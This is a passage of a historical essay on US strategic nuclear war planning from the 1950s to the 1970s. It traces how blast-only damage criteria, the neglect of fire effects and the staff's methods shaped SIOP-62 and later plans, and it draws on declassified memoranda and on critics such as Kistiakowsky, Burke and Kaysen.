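A companion paper, *Implications of Potential Weapon Developments for Strategic Bombing and Air Defense* (Hitch and Capron, 1952), gave figures for these terms. Complete destruction required 20 pounds per square inch for a soft target and 50 for a hard one. RAND classed refineries as soft, like aircraft factories. The paper thus rated refineries by the pressure they could withstand, even though they were full of fuel.

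Yet Hitch and Capron used the same blast figures to argue that a short target list would be enough to eliminate the Soviet Union's productive potential, because each bomb would also destroy so much around its target. They listed 72 Soviet plants that made up at least 80 percent of capacity in five industries, including steel and petroleum. Fewer than 60 bombs of 25 megatons could destroy them all, and would also kill about 15 million people. Official planners often considered much longer lists. Counting only blast made the damage estimates too low, but analysts could still see that a few dozen very large weapons could wreck an economy.

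Diplomats also learned to think of nuclear damage mainly as blast. In March 1957 Gerard Smith, the State Department's adviser on atomic energy, told Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that successful SAC strikes would cause tens of millions of Russian casualties. He illustrated the scale by saying that the planned megatonnage, if spread over all of Russia, would produce substantial overpressure everywhere. A briefing for Under Secretary Christian Herter that month included the amounts of heat needed to ignite wood and paper, but called blast the main cause of destruction to buildings. It recommended "cover" as protection against heat, although someone in a basement beneath a burning city would have been in great danger from heat and carbon monoxide.

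### The case for leaving fire out

The Air Force's vulnerability analysts knew that nuclear explosions could start mass fires. According to Burr, they left fire out because they thought it depended on too many unknowns to be predictable. They had good evidence for this. RAND also considered the effects of heat very uncertain, because they varied with the materials exposed and with the moisture and haze in the air. A planner who assigns a weapon months in advance can't know whether it will be raining over the target. The Strategic Bombing Survey's summary report, *The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki*, attributed the difference in destruction between the two cities partly to their layout and construction.

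The figures from Hiroshima must also have seemed to support calculating only blast, since severe damage to buildings extended over more than twice the area that burned. But Hiroshima was a poor guide to the weapons of the late 1950s, which could be hundreds of times more powerful, because the reach of heat grows faster with yield than the reach of blast.

The planners' usual caution also favored calculating only blast, since leaving out an effect that might not occur was safer than relying on it and finding the target still standing. But this caution does not prevent the opposite mistakes of buying and launching more weapons than the task requires and killing many more civilians than estimated.

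The argument from unpredictability is also weak because blast predictions were uncertain too, as Kephart's warning shows, and analysts handled that uncertainty with probabilities. They could have treated fire the same way, with a low figure for a damp, spread-out town and a higher one for a dense city. Leaving fire out amounted to assuming that it never destroys anything the blast leaves standing, which everyone involved knew was false. They disputed, or would have disputed if the question had come up, whether a rough estimate was better than none. Planners may reasonably have feared that rough numbers for fire would make a trusted system less reliable. Physicists returned to the question from the late 1970s.

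The question seems to have come up within the Air Force. The Nautilus Institute's *Lynn Eden/Hal Brode Nuclear Correspondence*, a catalogue of papers, lists a technical memorandum called *Fire Spread in Urban Areas* from the Physical Vulnerability Division, the office responsible for vulnerability numbers. The catalogue gives no date, and the title doesn't indicate what the author concluded, but the memorandum shows that someone in that office looked into fire.

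Other officials questioned the wider habit of counting only the primary damage. On 14 February 1957 Captain John Morse, special assistant to Atomic Energy Commission chairman Lewis Strauss, wrote to Strauss about how the military chose its weapons. Morse had directed atomic planning in the air operations branch of the US European Command. He described planners who required damage to concrete structures and wanted a high probability of cratering runways. With megaton weapons, he wrote, the "cumulative or ancillary effects" might equal or exceed the primary damage.

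Morse also told Strauss about a Pentagon study that had criticized planners for overlooking these "bonus" effects. According to the study, planners could achieve the destruction they wanted with smaller weapons if they counted the total impact of an explosion. Morse said the Pentagon "rigorously suppressed" the study and destroyed every copy.

If Morse was right, this was more than an oversight, because someone in the Pentagon had raised the problem and someone else had the resulting study destroyed. The evidence is thin, however. Morse's letter is a second-hand account of a lost document, and it does not identify who ordered the destruction or why. The only bonus effect it mentions is fallout. His description could also cover fire, but the known objections from senior officials to leaving fire out date from 1960, when they saw the first SIOP. Burr thinks the lost study was a forerunner of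 Project Budapest, the Army and Navy critique of Air Force planning that reached the Joint Chiefs in August 1957.

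## The first single war plan and its critics, 1960–1961

In Project Budapest in 1957, Army and Navy planners attacked the Air Force's methods, but the commands kept writing separate war plans until 1960. The Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff (JSTPS) then had to produce a single plan for all of them, SIOP-62, which it finished in about four months. Several senior officials examined the work that autumn and disliked much of it. Their letters are the best evidence of how much the computers in Omaha determined the plan.

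### Where the criteria came from

The commands had good reason to want a common plan. The Joint Chiefs of Staff later told President Kennedy that in March 1960 SAC was due to strike about half of the firmly scheduled targets and other commands the rest, and that more than one commander often had an interest in the same place. Planners met at worldwide conferences to sort out the overlaps. In *Rivalry Between Military Branches over Nuclear Targeting*, an interview with the Boston broadcaster WGBH, a naval officer who worked on nuclear operations at the time recalled that the planners compared their lists and then nobody really did anything about them.

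In August 1959 General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, put eighteen questions to his colleagues about what to target, who should choose the targets and whether the country needed a single plan. Meanwhile, a staff under Lieutenant General Hickey was working on Study 2009, which compared three target lists for a war in 1963. One list was mainly military, one was mainly cities and industry, and an "optimum mix" combined the two. The staff found shortcomings in the first two lists but no major ones in the mix, and concluded that a successful attack on the mix should let the United States "prevail". They also judged that the forces planned for 1963 could deliver the necessary weapons to each target with 75 to 90 percent assurance.

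Eisenhower approved the optimum mix in February 1960, along with the 75 percent minimum. In August the Joint Chiefs turned the mix into a targeting policy that required planners to destroy or neutralize the communist bloc's long-range nuclear forces and its main military and government control centres, and to attack its major cities to the general level of destruction in Study 2009.

The staff in Omaha appeared to be applying criteria set in Washington. Eisenhower asked his science adviser, the Harvard chemist George Kistiakowsky, to report on the staff's methods, and Kistiakowsky spent 3 to 5 November 1960 in briefings there with two colleagues, Herbert Scoville and George Rathjens. Kistiakowsky wrote in *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Eisenhower* that the staff was following Study 2009 closely. But Study 2009 had itself followed SAC's earlier war plans, ALPHA and BRAVO, and he described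 the new plan as a refinement, combination and expansion of them rather than a new approach.

The naval officer, who moved to Omaha in 1960 and later became the staff's deputy director, defended the staff by praising SAC's arithmetic and blaming the guidance for the number of weapons. He told WGBH that anyone who thought the plan excessive should have persuaded the President to change it. He was right that high damage requirements produce large numbers. But if Kistiakowsky was also right, the requirements had begun as SAC's own, and the President's approval had turned them into orders that SAC could cite. The officer also recalled, inexactly, that the guidance gave first priority to cities. The Joint Chiefs' policy listed nuclear forces first, and about 800 of the plan's roughly 1,000 aim points were military.

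The pace of the work and the make-up of the staff also favoured SAC's methods. The naval officer got a call on a Thursday morning ordering him to move to Omaha by Sunday afternoon. The staff adopted its ground rules in mid-September and had a finished plan to present on 1 December, which left little time to replace SAC's procedures. On 1 November Paul Blackburn, an officer on the Navy staff in Washington, counted 146 Air Force officers on the new staff, 41 from the Navy, 10 from the Army and 3 from the Marines (*Army participation in the NSTL/SIOP*, 1960). Every division chief came from the Air Force.

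### The size of the plan

If the United States had launched first, with time to prepare its whole force, it would have sent over 3,200 nuclear weapons against 1,060 aim points in the Soviet Union, China and their allies, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plans A "Hazard to Ourselves as Well as Our Enemy"* (2004). If it had retaliated with only its alert force, the bombers and missiles kept ready to launch at short notice, it would have sent 1,706 weapons against 725 aim points.

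Other sources give different numbers. Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist working in Kennedy's White House, summarized the plan and gave totals in *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), during that year's Berlin crisis. A few days later, the Joint Chiefs gave Kennedy different totals. The figure of 725 aim points comes from a Navy message of April 1961, which Burr discusses on Unredacted, the National Security Archive's blog.

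| Source | Date | Aim points | Weapons, alert force | Weapons, full force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC's history of SIOP-62 | Late 1960 | 1,043 | Not given | Not given |
| Navy message | April 1961 | 725 (alert force only) | 1,706 | Not given |
| Kaysen | 5 September 1961 | 1,077 (480 for the alert force) | 1,447 | 3,423 |
| Joint Chiefs of Staff | 13 September 1961 | 1,060 | 1,685 | 3,267 |

Some of this variation arose because planners amended the SIOP throughout its life, as new missiles arrived and older bombers retired. Kaysen and the Joint Chiefs started from the same 3,729 installations, so only the grouping into aim points had changed. Censorship accounts for some more of the variation. Burr first estimated about 1,700 aim points from the documents then available, and the figure of 1,043 emerged only after an appeals panel released more of SAC's history in 2009. But amendments can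 hardly explain why the alert force has 480 aim points in one paper and 725 in another. Kaysen found that one of his sources gave two totals for bombers and missiles, 2,258 and 2,338, without explaining the difference.

The estimates of deaths differ more. The journalist Fred Kaplan saw the Navy's files in 1981, during a brief period when they were open. *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2018) gives his figures as 175 million Russians and Chinese killed by the alert force, and 285 million killed and 40 million injured by the full force, which carried 7,847 megatons. The Joint Chiefs' own estimate of June 1961 put losses from the full force at 54 percent of the Soviet population and 16 percent of the Chinese. Unredacted converts these to 108 million and 104 million people, but it gives the Soviet population as 217 million, and 54 percent of that is about 117 million. With that correction, the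 total is about 220 million, still well below Kaplan's 285 million.

The method of counting probably explains much of the gap. Kaysen noted that the official casualty figures covered only the first 72 hours, so they left out later deaths from fallout. The planners also assumed that shelter would block some of the radiation, which lowered the count, and that at least one weapon would reach every aim point, which raised it. Neither total included people killed by mass fires. The Joint Chiefs expected 2.6 million casualties in Poland, where the Soviets had air defence sites.

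Kaysen also recorded how likely the planners thought each weapon was to arrive. The average was 52.3 percent for missiles, 63.1 percent for aircraft that could fly in all weathers, 35.5 percent for those that could not, and 56.8 percent for all weapons together. With the rule for independent weapons, an average of 56.8 percent gives the following chances that at least one arrives:

| Weapons sent | Chance that at least one arrives |
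|---|---|
| 1 | 57% |
| 2 | 81% |
| 3 | 92% |
| 4 | 96.5% |
| 5 | 98.5% |

Two average weapons were therefore enough to meet the President's 75 percent minimum, but the planners' assurance averaged 85 percent according to SAC's history and 87 percent according to Kaysen. Blackburn reported 97 percent for some 200 aim points, which takes five average weapons per aim point. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the Chief of Naval Operations, wrote about the new plan in *Memorandum From Burke to Flag and General Officers* that at high assurance levels planners reach "the flat part of the curve", where each extra weapon adds little.

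The staff's ground rules gave it a further reason to add weapons. Planners were to schedule only the weapons each target needed but also, as Blouin and Ingelido recorded, to give all forces available during 1961 a part in the plan. Bombers that needed time to prepare would raise the reliability of attacks on targets the alert force had already struck, or extend the plan to lesser targets. Because the plan had to include every available weapon, calculations of need could not determine the total. Blackburn complained that the staff had produced an "open ended capabilities plan" when it was supposed to start from a minimum list of targets. Burke accepted that the rules allowed the staff to use all the forces but doubted that the attack needed them all.

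### Judgment at every step

Much of the briefing Kistiakowsky heard in Omaha stressed that the procedure was objective and made extensive use of machine calculation. But he told Eisenhower that he had found so many consecutive steps involving judgment that the point system for ranking targets and the machine calculations based on it seemed to be "of very secondary importance".

The point system was supposed to express each target's military worth as a number. According to Kaysen, the whole list was worth about five million points, and planners gave each installation a share based on its importance. They then assigned the most valuable aim points to the forces most likely to reach and destroy them.

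According to Burke, SAC assigned points to military installations and control centres on one scale, ALFA (Burke's spelling), and to cities and industry on another, BRAVO. To build the optimum mix, the planners had to rank both kinds of target on one list. They found that the two scales were not mathematically compatible, so they combined them into a third, OMEGA. Burke called the result an arbitrary judgment with "no real mathematical validity".

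Combining ALFA and BRAVO points on one scale requires a judgment about how much a factory matters compared with an airfield, and neither set of points supplies it. Suppose one aim point covers an airfield worth 60 ALFA points and another covers a group of factories worth 100 BRAVO points. If a BRAVO point counts the same as an ALFA point, the factories come first, 100 to 60. If it counts half as much, the airfield comes first, 60 to 50. A computer will find the best set of aim points under either weighting, and the printout will look equally precise. The "optimum mix" therefore had no meaning until someone had chosen the weighting.

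Burke and Kistiakowsky disagreed about how much the points mattered. Burke wrote that they had governed the target list "in large measure", while Kistiakowsky thought them secondary. They may have been describing different stages, since Burke was discussing which targets went on the list and Kistiakowsky the whole procedure, including the assignment of weapons. Neither wanted to abandon scoring, and the Navy was developing its own point system at the David Taylor Model Basin, its ship research laboratory.

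Kistiakowsky was more critical of the later steps. He described the placing of aim points near neighbouring targets as "quasi-objective machine operations". Weapons were assigned by a complex procedure whose logic was "not wholly clear" to him. He reported that the staff calculated two very important aspects of the plan by machine and then redid them by judgment, so that the machine calculations were "in effect not used". Censors have removed the passage that identifies these two aspects, but both were probably part of the assignment of weapons, which he was describing just before the cut.

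These findings count against the simple charge that the computers caused the excess. If planners replaced the machine's answers with their own, the plan's size came from their judgment and their instructions. The machines may instead have served to make the plan look more objective to visitors. There is little evidence that this worked, because the visitor who left the fullest account saw through it in three days. Other visitors may have been easier to impress, but nobody in the approval meeting is on record as deferring to the calculations.

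Kistiakowsky's greatest worry about the computers was their use in future plans for a smaller force, such as the part that might survive a Soviet surprise attack. An inefficient assignment of those weapons would produce a low damage figure, which could become "evidence" (his quotation marks) that the United States had too few weapons. He thought unsound calculations did no grave harm while the plan used the entire alert force, because that force was so large that the expected damage was enormous anyway.

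Suppose 300 weapons survive, there are 200 important targets, and each weapon has a 0.6 chance of destroying its target. A staff that insists on three weapons per target covers 100 targets and destroys about 94 of them on average. A staff that assigns one weapon to every target and a second to half of them destroys about 144. Under the first plan more than half the targets survive, and a general could honestly ask Congress for several hundred more weapons, though the fault would lie in how the weapons were assigned.

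Burke also wrote that the target list was probably bigger than necessary, and that its size would largely determine future force levels and which weapon systems the country bought. A calculation in a war plan could thus be used to argue for a larger force. Both men were warning of a danger, and neither showed that it had already happened.

Kistiakowsky wanted more and better mathematics. He told Eisenhower that the programming could be improved and that the most competent people, such as those in the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, should work on it. He thought that the staff's machines were too weak a check on its judgment, which is a different complaint from saying that officers trusted computers too much.

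The staff's fallout estimates assumed that only one weapon would go off at each aim point, according to Strategic Air Command's history of the following year's plan. The damage calculation assumed that three were sent on average, because many would fail. With Kaysen's figures of 3,423 weapons and an average delivery chance of 56.8 percent, nearly two per aim point would have arrived. The Joint Chiefs had limited the radiation that could fall on friendly countries, and Burke reported that the planners changed the weights of weapons and the types of delivery several times until the estimated fallout at selected check points came within the limits. The same SAC history states that the plan stayed within them, but Burr reports that SAC's earlier history of SIOP-62 says the strikes would have exceeded them. Blackburn thought that the staff had generally ignored the limits "in the name of military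 necessity".

The planners also erred in the opposite direction by making no allowance for the destruction of American bases. In a retaliatory strike, many bombers would have been destroyed on their runways, and the average weapon's chance of arriving would have been far below 56.8 percent. If half the weapons were lost this way, assigning three to each aim point would give only about a 63 percent chance that at least one arrived. Kaysen concluded that the planners' averages could be much too high in some circumstances and much too low in others, and that the damage estimates did not deserve great confidence, however refined the arithmetic.

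### Comparisons with 1945

Several critics tested the plan by asking what it would do to cities like Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Under the plan's damage criteria, according to the National Security Archive, a Soviet city the size of Nagasaki would receive three 80-kiloton weapons. The bomb that devastated Nagasaki had a yield of 20 to 22 kilotons. The three weapons together would have had about eleven times that yield, though some may have been included in case others failed to arrive.

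Blackburn's version removes that doubt because he counted only the yield that had to reach the point of release. He wrote that, by the staff's reckoning, it would take 300 to 500 kilotons at the release line to match the damage that about 20 kilotons had done at Hiroshima. He cautioned that his information was fragmentary, and he was writing to recruit the Army to the Navy's side, but Burke wrote much the same a month later. In a passage that Burr quotes from the Navy's copy of the letter, Burke observed that installations at Hiroshima that could no longer operate at all and were never repaired would not have met the plan's damage criteria.

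The criteria could give this odd result because they described the state of structures. Kaysen's summary defined "destroyed" as damage that stopped production until the installation was essentially rebuilt, and said this meant collapse or severe damage to all principal structures. A concrete factory building with its machines burned out and its workers dead would produce nothing, but its frame might still be standing. Burke thought the photographs illustrating "moderate" damage looked "pretty severe". The naval officer in the WGBH interview joked that moderate damage meant gravel and severe damage meant dust, and that the guidance required dust.

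George Rathjens made a different comparison, using the plan's list of weapons. In Omaha, he asked for an atlas and picked the Soviet city he thought most resembled Hiroshima. He told WGBH that the plan allocated four weapons to it. One had a yield of 4.5 megatons, about three hundred times that of the Hiroshima bomb, and he believed the three backups were each over a megaton.

Rathjens was recalling the episode years later, did not name the city, and judged its likeness to Hiroshima from a map. The city may also have contained military targets that an atlas would not show. He called the staff's approach rational in a sense, since it specified levels of damage and used a computer code to allocate weapons to achieve them, but he was struck by the result for one place that he could picture.

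### Why they approved it

On 1 and 2 December 1960 Gates, the Joint Chiefs and the commanders of the major commands met in Omaha to hear General Power present the plan. Burke called the presentation comprehensive and "very smooth". The briefings were long and complex, and Gates and the naval officers asked nearly all the questions. Nobody at the meeting had studied the plan, and the target list would not be available for several more days. They approved the plan anyway, and Burke wrote that there was great pressure to do so.

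SIOP-62 was approved partly under pressure, but all the commanders also agreed that it was better than what it replaced. Officers from several services had coordinated routes and timing so that one command's bombers would not fly into another's explosions. Even Burke and Kistiakowsky, two of the plan's sharpest critics, preferred it to several uncoordinated plans. Burke, who had fought against giving SAC the planning role, justified his approval partly by noting that Navy people had worked on the plan. He called it a good first effort, on the understanding that the Joint Chiefs would change the directives before the next one. Kistiakowsky judged it the best plan anyone could expect under the circumstances and recommended putting it into effect.

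Assigning several weapons to one target could also be defended on practical grounds, since early missiles were unreliable and the staff had very little data on them. Burke noticed that the staff was scheduling many missiles and then backing up each one with an aircraft, which he thought "probably" reasonable until there was better data. Phil Walton, a retired Air Force officer, went further in a comment on Unredacted. He wrote that fewer than half of the early missiles and B-52 bombers were on alert at any time, so important targets needed weapons of different types from different places. Walton joined SAC's missile force in 1970 and did not witness the first plan. The low delivery figures in Kaysen's table support his point about reliability, but they do not explain why assurance had to reach 97 percent.

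General Lyman Lemnitzer, Twining's successor as chairman of the Joint Chiefs, presented the official case to Kennedy in September 1961. He argued that after an all-out Soviet attack, American commanders would have damaged communications and little time, so simplicity had to come first. The staff had designed the attack as a whole, with early strikes clearing a path for later ones, and could not rework it quickly once the order went out. Sparing the cities, he said, would save fewer lives than a civilian might expect, because many military targets lay close to them and fallout would spread. The Soviets would probably not be able to tell a limited attack from a total one. The Joint Chiefs allowed that the President could withhold strikes against the smaller communist countries, or even against cities, at "grave" risk.

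The argument about simplicity is serious, and later planners who tried to add choices had to answer it. But parts of the case for the plan took the plan's own design for granted. Limiting the attack to military targets made little difference to casualties partly because the list held some 800 military aim points and the weapons were so large. The size of the attack also gave little protection. Three months earlier, according to Unredacted, the Joint Chiefs had estimated that even an American first strike would severely damage only 42 percent of the Soviet Union's strategic attack forces. The commandant of the Marine Corps objected that the plan used a single list of countries and did not distinguish between those at war with the United States and those that were not.

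On 25 November, after Kistiakowsky briefed him, Eisenhower told his naval aide that the presentation had "frightened the devil out of me". According to Burr, the number of targets surprised Eisenhower, and he wondered whether it might be better for SAC to make one strike on each target instead of ten. Rathjens remembered that Eisenhower was visibly upset and expressed concern about Power's position. Rathjens expected SAC to have a new commander within a week and was astonished when Eisenhower did nothing.

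Burr argues that it was too late to change the plan, since Eisenhower had less than two months left in office. But Eisenhower had also approved the optimum mix and the minimum assurance himself, and the adviser who had just alarmed him was recommending approval. He could not easily have rejected a plan that followed his own directive. He could have ordered a new directive, as Kistiakowsky proposed, but he left that to his successor.

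The historian David Alan Rosenberg called SIOP-62 a "technical triumph in the history of war planning". He also called it an American Schlieffen Plan, after the inflexible German war plan of 1914, and thought it had an even less tenable basis in political and military realities. His criticism of the strategy is easier to support than his praise for the technique. The staff coordinated more than 2,000 bombers and missiles from 112 bases in four months, which was a remarkable feat, but it also invented a scale to combine its target scores and counted only one weapon per aim point when it calculated fallout. Rosenberg also described the plan as the "institutionalization of overkill", and it did turn SAC's criteria into national policy.

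### The fire objection and the planners' reply

Word that the plan ignored fire reached the highest levels of the government within a few days in late 1960. On 23 November Brigadier General George Brown, Gates's military assistant, wrote to Power that the Secretary thought the plan needed more work. Brown explained that counting only blast had perhaps made the requirement for weapons unrealistically high, and that the staff had made no effort to include thermal effects or even radiation. Two days later Kistiakowsky told Eisenhower that the staff had used blast as its only criterion of damage and neglected heat, the fires it would cause, and fallout. Early in December Burke wrote to his admirals that it was "certain that there will be many firestorms", along with neutron damage, outside the area of blast damage.

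Burr thinks that Burke or Kistiakowsky may have drawn Gates's attention to the problem, so the three may not have discovered it independently. Still, the Secretary of Defense, the head of the Navy and the President's science adviser had all put the objection in writing before the plan took effect. On 20 January 1961, the day he left office, Gates sent the chairman of the Joint Chiefs a memorandum on refining the plan, and the Joint Chiefs circulated it with extracts from Kistiakowsky's report. When they asked the services and commands for comments, the Army, the Navy and the Atlantic and Pacific commands all wanted damage criteria that included fire and radiation as well as blast, which they argued would allow a lighter attack on each target.

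In April 1961 the Joint Chiefs told the Omaha staff to study its damage criteria, among other subjects. The staff finished its report on 3 June, and censors have since removed most of it. The surviving text begins with the vulnerability number system for predicting blast and turns to fire on page 10. The analysts noted that the spread of fire depended on several conditions, reviewed what had happened in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and concluded that firestorms were "not a special characteristic of nuclear explosions. They may or may not occur."

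This was a fair description of firestorms, but the staff gave other uncertain events a probability instead of leaving them out. For aircraft that needed to see their targets, the planners worked out the probability that a crew would identify the right one in darkness or bad weather, and added weapons to make up for the expected failures. A similar probability for clear, dry conditions would have helped them begin to predict fire. The staff accounted for bad weather, which increased the number of weapons required, but not for good weather, which might have reduced it.

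The analysts also answered a narrower question than their critics had asked. Gates had written of thermal effects and Kistiakowsky of fires, but the reply dealt with firestorms. An ordinary fire can burn down a factory, and enough of them will destroy a district without merging into a firestorm. The analysts cited Nagasaki as proof that a nuclear explosion need not start a firestorm. Burr, following Eden and the physicist Theodore Postol, disputes this. The city lay in a valley that sloped upwards, and Postol compared it to Hiroshima in a fireplace, with the slope drawing the fire up like a flue. Even if the staff were right about Nagasaki, Hiroshima had suffered a firestorm, and two cases can't justify a probability of zero.

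Counting fire damage might not have made SIOP-62 smaller. The ground rules required a target for every available weapon, so if the staff had needed fewer weapons for one steelworks, it would probably have sent the rest to lesser targets. But counting fire would have changed the number of weapons required, and Burke expected such requirements to shape what the country bought next. It would also have raised the estimates of civilian deaths, which the President and his advisers already found appalling.

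Power did not think the methods needed an overhaul. He told the Joint Chiefs in February 1961 that the existing guidance was adequate for the next plan, and he repeated this in June and July, though he acknowledged that certain planning factors would need revision. When he forwarded a study on methodology in late June, he assured them that his staff had completed further "improvements and refinements". The Atlantic and Pacific commanders' representatives in Omaha disagreed. They said the methods for 1963 were, for all practical purposes, still those of 1962, and the new plan would have the same defects as the old one.

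## More options and larger programs, 1961–1978

The Atlantic and Pacific commanders' representatives in Omaha complained in June 1961, four months before the staff received its instructions for the next plan. They objected to the unchanged methods and, according to Strategic Air Command's history of SIOP-63, also thought the weapon requirements for SIOP-62 had been "far in excess" of the need. The Atlantic representative wanted the smallest target list that would satisfy the Joint Chiefs, fewer weapons against it, and attacks that put enemy forces out of action without destroying them completely. The Pacific representative predicted that the staff would again find a use for every available weapon and put them all into the largest first strike possible.

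The plan that took effect on 1 August 1962 is a fair test of these predictions. By then the Joint Chiefs had rewritten the guidance, and the staff had twice as long to prepare the plan.

### Five options

In May 1961 the Joint Chiefs sent the main commanders a policy memorandum from Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric. According to Burr, Daniel Ellsberg, then working in the Pentagon, had drafted it. In it, Gilpatric asked how the commanders could keep some forces in reserve, avoid cities and government centres, and leave particular countries out of an attack. The commanders accepted the aim but urged caution, arguing that they could not spare any militarily important target until American forces could survive a Soviet attack and strike back.

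The new guidance, which reached Omaha on 30 October, sorted the targets into three tasks. Task I covered Soviet and Chinese nuclear forces, and Task II covered other military targets outside the major cities. Task III covered military targets inside the cities, along with selected industry and government centres. Options I and II were pre-emptive strikes, to be used if there was firm intelligence that the Soviet bloc was about to attack. Option I covered Task I, and option II covered Tasks I and II. Options III, IV and V were retaliatory strikes on the targets in Task I, Tasks I and II, and all three tasks, respectively. The President could exclude China or any Soviet ally from any option. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara hoped that if the United States could spare Soviet cities, the Soviet Union would have a reason to spare American ones.

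General Lemnitzer doubted that anyone would ever use option III, and the staff assigned forces to it last. When options needed the same forces, planners had guidance to favour option V, the largest.

Damage requirements stayed high. Besides the 90 percent expectancy of severe damage to the main nuclear sites, the Joint Chiefs wanted enough weapons in Task III to do "significant damage" to 70 percent of the floor space in the 100 largest Soviet and Chinese cities. The guidance used floor space only to set the size of that force, not as a target.

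### The computer's share of the work

Turning this guidance into a plan took about ten steps, and Strategic Air Command's history mentions a computer in four of them.

| Step | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Compile an inventory of some 12,000 installations | Air Force analysts, with the Army and Navy |
| Pick out the strategically significant ones and file them on tape | The staff, using the Joint Chiefs' criteria; a computer held the file |
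| Score each installation's worth within the tasks | Probably the staff; the history mentions no machine |
| Group neighbouring installations into target islands | Computer |
| Find the fewest aim points that meet the damage criteria | Computer |
| Try a weapon on each aim point and weigh damage, fallout and nearby cities | Probably the staff |
| Settle the chances that a weapon fails, misses or meets defences | Committees, with General Power deciding disputes |
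| Choose a sortie and route for each aim point | Planners, one sortie at a time |
| Write detailed flight plans | The commands that owned the forces |
| Resolve conflicts in timing | Computer |

The computer optimized only one step, the search for the fewest aim points, and this helped limit excess. But it minimized only the number of aim points, not the number of weapons sent to each, and the staff had already decided which installations to attack. Using fewer aim points can also require larger weapons, because a single explosion has to reach the outlying installations. The result also depended on the staff's estimate of how far damage would reach. A wider radius that allowed for fire could have let one aim point cover more installations.

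People argued over most of the remaining numbers. For SIOP-62 the planners had assumed that a bomber crossing an area of unknown defences had a 1 percent chance of being lost for every 100 nautical miles. All but the SAC and Air Force representatives voted to drop this factor, but Power halved it instead. This cut the assumed loss over a distance of 1,000 miles from about 10 percent to about 5 percent. A committee recommended assuming that 2 percent of bombs would be duds, but Power kept the earlier figure of 5 percent. The committee's estimates of the aiming error for certain all-weather aircraft ranged from 600 to 3,000 feet. Power accepted whatever figure each command proposed for its own aircraft.

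These choices could matter more than the computer's calculations. If a weapon can destroy its target from anywhere within 3,000 feet, one arriving weapon is practically certain to succeed with an aiming error of 600 feet, but with an error of 3,000 feet, four must arrive to meet a required 90 percent chance of destruction.

The planners also corrected an omission that Kaysen had criticized, by allowing for the destruction of American bombers and missiles before launch. SAC's representative wanted to leave this out, and others questioned the old intelligence estimate behind the figures. Power understood that the Joint Chiefs wanted the factor and put it in. The Pacific commander objected that it belonged in the later assessment of damage, not in the assignment of weapons. Using this more realistic assumption to assign weapons could make the plan larger. If each weapon has a 0.6 chance of success,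 three will meet a 90 percent requirement. If half the force might be destroyed before launch, the chance falls to 0.3 and seven weapons are needed. Using the factor only in the assessment would have lowered the predicted damage without changing the number of weapons.

Fallout was the one constraint the staff could not meet. SIOP-62 had counted the fallout from one weapon at each aim point, and the new guidance required planners to add up the doses. They changed weapon sizes, burst heights, tactics and delivery vehicles, but in May 1962 the expected doses at some monitoring points still exceeded the Joint Chiefs' limits. The Joint Chiefs approved the plan on 19 June and asked the staff to keep trying. Burr thinks the limits may have conflicted with the required damage, and that damage took priority.

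### What 4,000 courses of action changed

The finished plan offered as many as 4,000 different courses of action, by Strategic Air Command's count. The history does not explain the figure, but combining a few choices can easily produce numbers of that size. Five options, combined with the choice to include or leave out each of seven countries, give 5 × 2⁷ = 640 combinations, and several levels of readiness would multiply that again.

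Preparing the options took real work, because the plan used 1,712 aircraft and each might have a different target under each option. The President could now order an attack on the Soviet Union alone, or on nuclear forces alone, which SIOP-62 had allowed only to a limited degree. But the planners had prepared all 4,000 courses from the same kinds of damage requirement. In August 1962 the plan committed 3,419 weapons, not including the European command's, compared with the 3,423 that Kaysen had counted in SIOP-62. Burr cites an estimate of about 80 weapons for the Moscow area alone. Few missiles were available, and the staff needed them early, so none could serve as a protected reserve.

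There was also some doubt that a President could use the choices. Vice Admiral Parker, Power's deputy until January 1962, thought communications might not survive a nuclear attack and preferred to trust the commander on the spot. His successor, Admiral Roy Johnson, later said that the SAC people "never seemed to be satisfied that to kill once was enough". He blamed SAC's wish for prestige, forces and money. Johnson's own service, the Navy, competed for the same money, but he had helped run the staff that wrote the plan.

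The Pacific representative had been right on the main point. The guidance told the staff to use available forces to "maximize the achievement of the objectives", so every weapon would again get a target. Describing the task this way had helped the Air Force before. Kent (2008), in *Thinking About America's Defense*, describes how he prepared the Air Force's case for the Omaha meeting of December 1960, when he was a colonel on its staff. He planned to present the SIOP purely as the best use of the forces in hand and to treat whether it did too much or too little damage as a separate question. Power asked the Navy and Army for changes to the assignment of weapons, accepted all the changes they proposed, and told Gates that nobody disputed the plan itself. Kent dates the meeting more than two weeks too late, and he was describing his own success. Still, his account explains how the plan could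 go through while the objections to overkill and to the damage estimates remained unresolved.

In September 1961 Kaysen had observed that working back from aim points to aircraft "usually results in an answer of mass", and asked instead how small a first strike on Soviet long-range forces could be. He counted 46 bomber bases, 26 staging bases and 16 aim points at missile sites, or 88 in all. Strikes on the staging bases could wait an hour, which left 62 points for the first wave. If 21 bombers each hit two neighbouring points, 41 bombers could cover all 62, and 55 would allow for losing a quarter on the way. He estimated that the initial raid would probably kill not much more than 500,000 people. By comparison, the alert force under SIOP-62 would have killed 37 percent of the Soviet population.

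Kaysen called the allowance for losses "quite arbitrary" and admitted that some Soviet forces might escape. A plan with so few deaths might also have made a President more willing to strike first. But Kaysen had used only a short list and some division to reach an answer about a fortieth the size of the official one.

Later plans kept the form of SIOP-63 until the mid-1970s. In 1971 the five options looked like this, according to Burr (2005), in *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People*:

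| Option in 1971 | Weapons | Installations |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-emptive, nuclear forces | 3,200 | 1,700 |
| Pre-emptive, nuclear and other military | 3,500 | 2,200 |
| Pre-emptive, all targets | 4,200 | 6,500 |
| Retaliatory, nuclear and other military | 3,200 | 2,100 |
| Retaliatory, all targets | 4,000 | 6,400 |

The smallest attack used about three-quarters as many weapons as the largest. Attacks on nuclear forces used nearly two weapons per installation, while including the city targets, which stood close together, added thousands of installations but required only a few hundred more weapons. The list no longer included the option that Lemnitzer doubted, but it now included a pre-emptive attack on everything. There was no formal presidential directive for much smaller attacks until 1974.

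McNamara, who had pressed for the options, later said that in a crisis he and the President could have cut back the strikes. He also conceded that he "never did modify the SIOP to reflect realistic alternatives" (National Security Archive, 2018).

### The Navy's simulation

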